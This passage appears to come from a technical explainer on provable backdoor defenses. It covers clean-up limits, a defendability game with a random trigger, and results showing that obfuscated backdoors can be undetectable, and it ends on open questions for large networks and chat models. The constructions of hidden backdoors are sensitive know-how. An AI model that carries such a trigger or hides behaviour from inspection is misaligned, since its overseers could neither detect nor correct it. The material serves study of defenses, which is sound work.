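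For yes-or-no labels, the accuracy requirement allows the model to be wrong on at most $(\tau/12)^2$ of inputs. Since no weight can exceed 1, that is never more than about 0.7%, so Eve's tax model, which is wrong on 10% of filings, wouldn't qualify. For decision trees of depth $\log_2 n$, Goldwasser and colleagues take $\tau=2/n$, so with $n=100$ the model could make only one error in 360,000. When the requirement is met, cleaning takes polynomial time, while the method they cite for learning such functions from random samples takes time of about $n^{\log n}$.

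### Where provable clean-up stops

No mitigator that works only by querying the model can beat retraining for every possible distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues derive this from a 2009 theorem by Feldman. Suppose an algorithm learns well from any distribution when it can query the label of any input. A learner without query access can draw a large enough random sample and run the algorithm as though the sample were the whole population. The learner has every label in the sample, so it can answer the algorithm's queries itself, and query access therefore saves nothing substantial.

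If Eve is honest and its model is always right, cleaning the model amounts to learning with questions, which in general is no easier than learning from samples. The argument doesn't cover evenly distributed inputs, because a finite sample is very far from evenly spread over all possible inputs. That is why the mitigators above can exist.

Even with evenly distributed inputs, clean-up needs labels with some structure. If the correct label of each of the $2^n$ inputs is an independent coin flip, knowing one label doesn't help in guessing another, and Eve's model is useful only for looking up labels. In that case, a mitigator that uses $k$ samples and $q$ queries does no better than a learner that draws about $2(k+q)$ samples, provided $k$ and $q$ are each at most a quarter of the number of inputs. Both results concern defenders who only query the model, and a defender who can read its weights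 might do better.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, do let the defender read the model. Their definition is a game in which every model gives yes-or-no answers and belongs to a known class $\mathcal{F}$:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $D$ and an original model $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
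2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$ that disagrees with $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each half the time, and has to say which.

The class is defendable if the defender can win with high probability. Here the trigger is a single complete input, not a pattern that the attacker adds to other inputs.

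The defender has to detect whether the backdoor is active. With two labels, this amounts to recovering the label, because a defender who knows that the backdoor is active can flip the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore describe the game as requiring essentially exact recovery, but their own definition requires only canonical answers that are accurate on average.

| | Canonicalization | Defendability game |
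|---|---|---|
| Who picks the data distribution | Nature | The attacker |
| Who picks the input | The attacker | Chance |
| Correct labels | May be noisy | Match a function in the class exactly |
| Defender's access to the model | Queries only | Full description |
| Fresh, correctly labelled samples | Some mitigators use them | None |

The random trigger is essential. If every model in a class outputs "yes" on exactly one input, an attacker who knew $x^*$ from the start could choose an $f$ that outputs "yes" on $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs "yes" on some other input. The defender then could not tell the backdoored model from an ordinary one.

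### What a defender can win

Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of winning approaches 1 exactly when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$. Here $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible combination. The defender collects about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples labelled by the suspect model and uses them to predict the label of the input in question. The chance that such a batch contains an altered label is at most one in five. The defender repeats this with many batches and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the model's answer.

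This can take exponential time, but there is a fast version for any class that a computer can learn efficiently. For some classes, such as decision trees, defence is even easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each question halves the share of uniformly random inputs that follow a given path. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore involve a very long path, so the defender rejects any input that takes one. False alarms are rare because, in a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about 0.1% of random inputs go through 20 or more questions.

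The negative result covers all circuits of polynomial size, which include almost any practical program. It assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that its code doesn't reveal which of several equivalent programs it came from. The attacker obfuscates a function whose answers look random, then makes a second obfuscated copy with only the answer at $x^*$ flipped. No polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the complete circuit and the trigger.

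### The distance to large neural networks

An attack on real networks using this kind of obfuscation would be far too slow at present, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe such constructions as far from practical. Their own backdoor is simpler, but it needs a fixed random first layer, and the remaining layers must roughly preserve distances between inputs. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuit, but find it plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

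The attack in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* works on modern networks. None of the five defences tested, including Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse, neutralised it without making the model unusable. Its undetectability rests on an unproven conjecture. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) calls removing a backdoor without first detecting it the natural response when a defender can't obtain representative examples of the trigger.

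But nobody has shown how to do that for a large network. The mitigators need uniformly distributed inputs, and photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. An image drawn uniformly at random is noise, and a road-sign network's label for noise is no evidence about a stop sign. The defender would need a way to turn one photograph of a sign into several others that each look like a randomly chosen photograph, and whose labels together determine the original's label.

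The same problem arises with text. Alam and Saalmann list the open questions from the April 2026 lecture by Neekon Vafa, a co-author of the 2024 paper. They include how well this kind of clean-up can work in practice and whether natural language is "randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way". For a chat model, random self-reducibility would mean replacing a user's question with several random-looking ones and working out the answer to the original from the replies.
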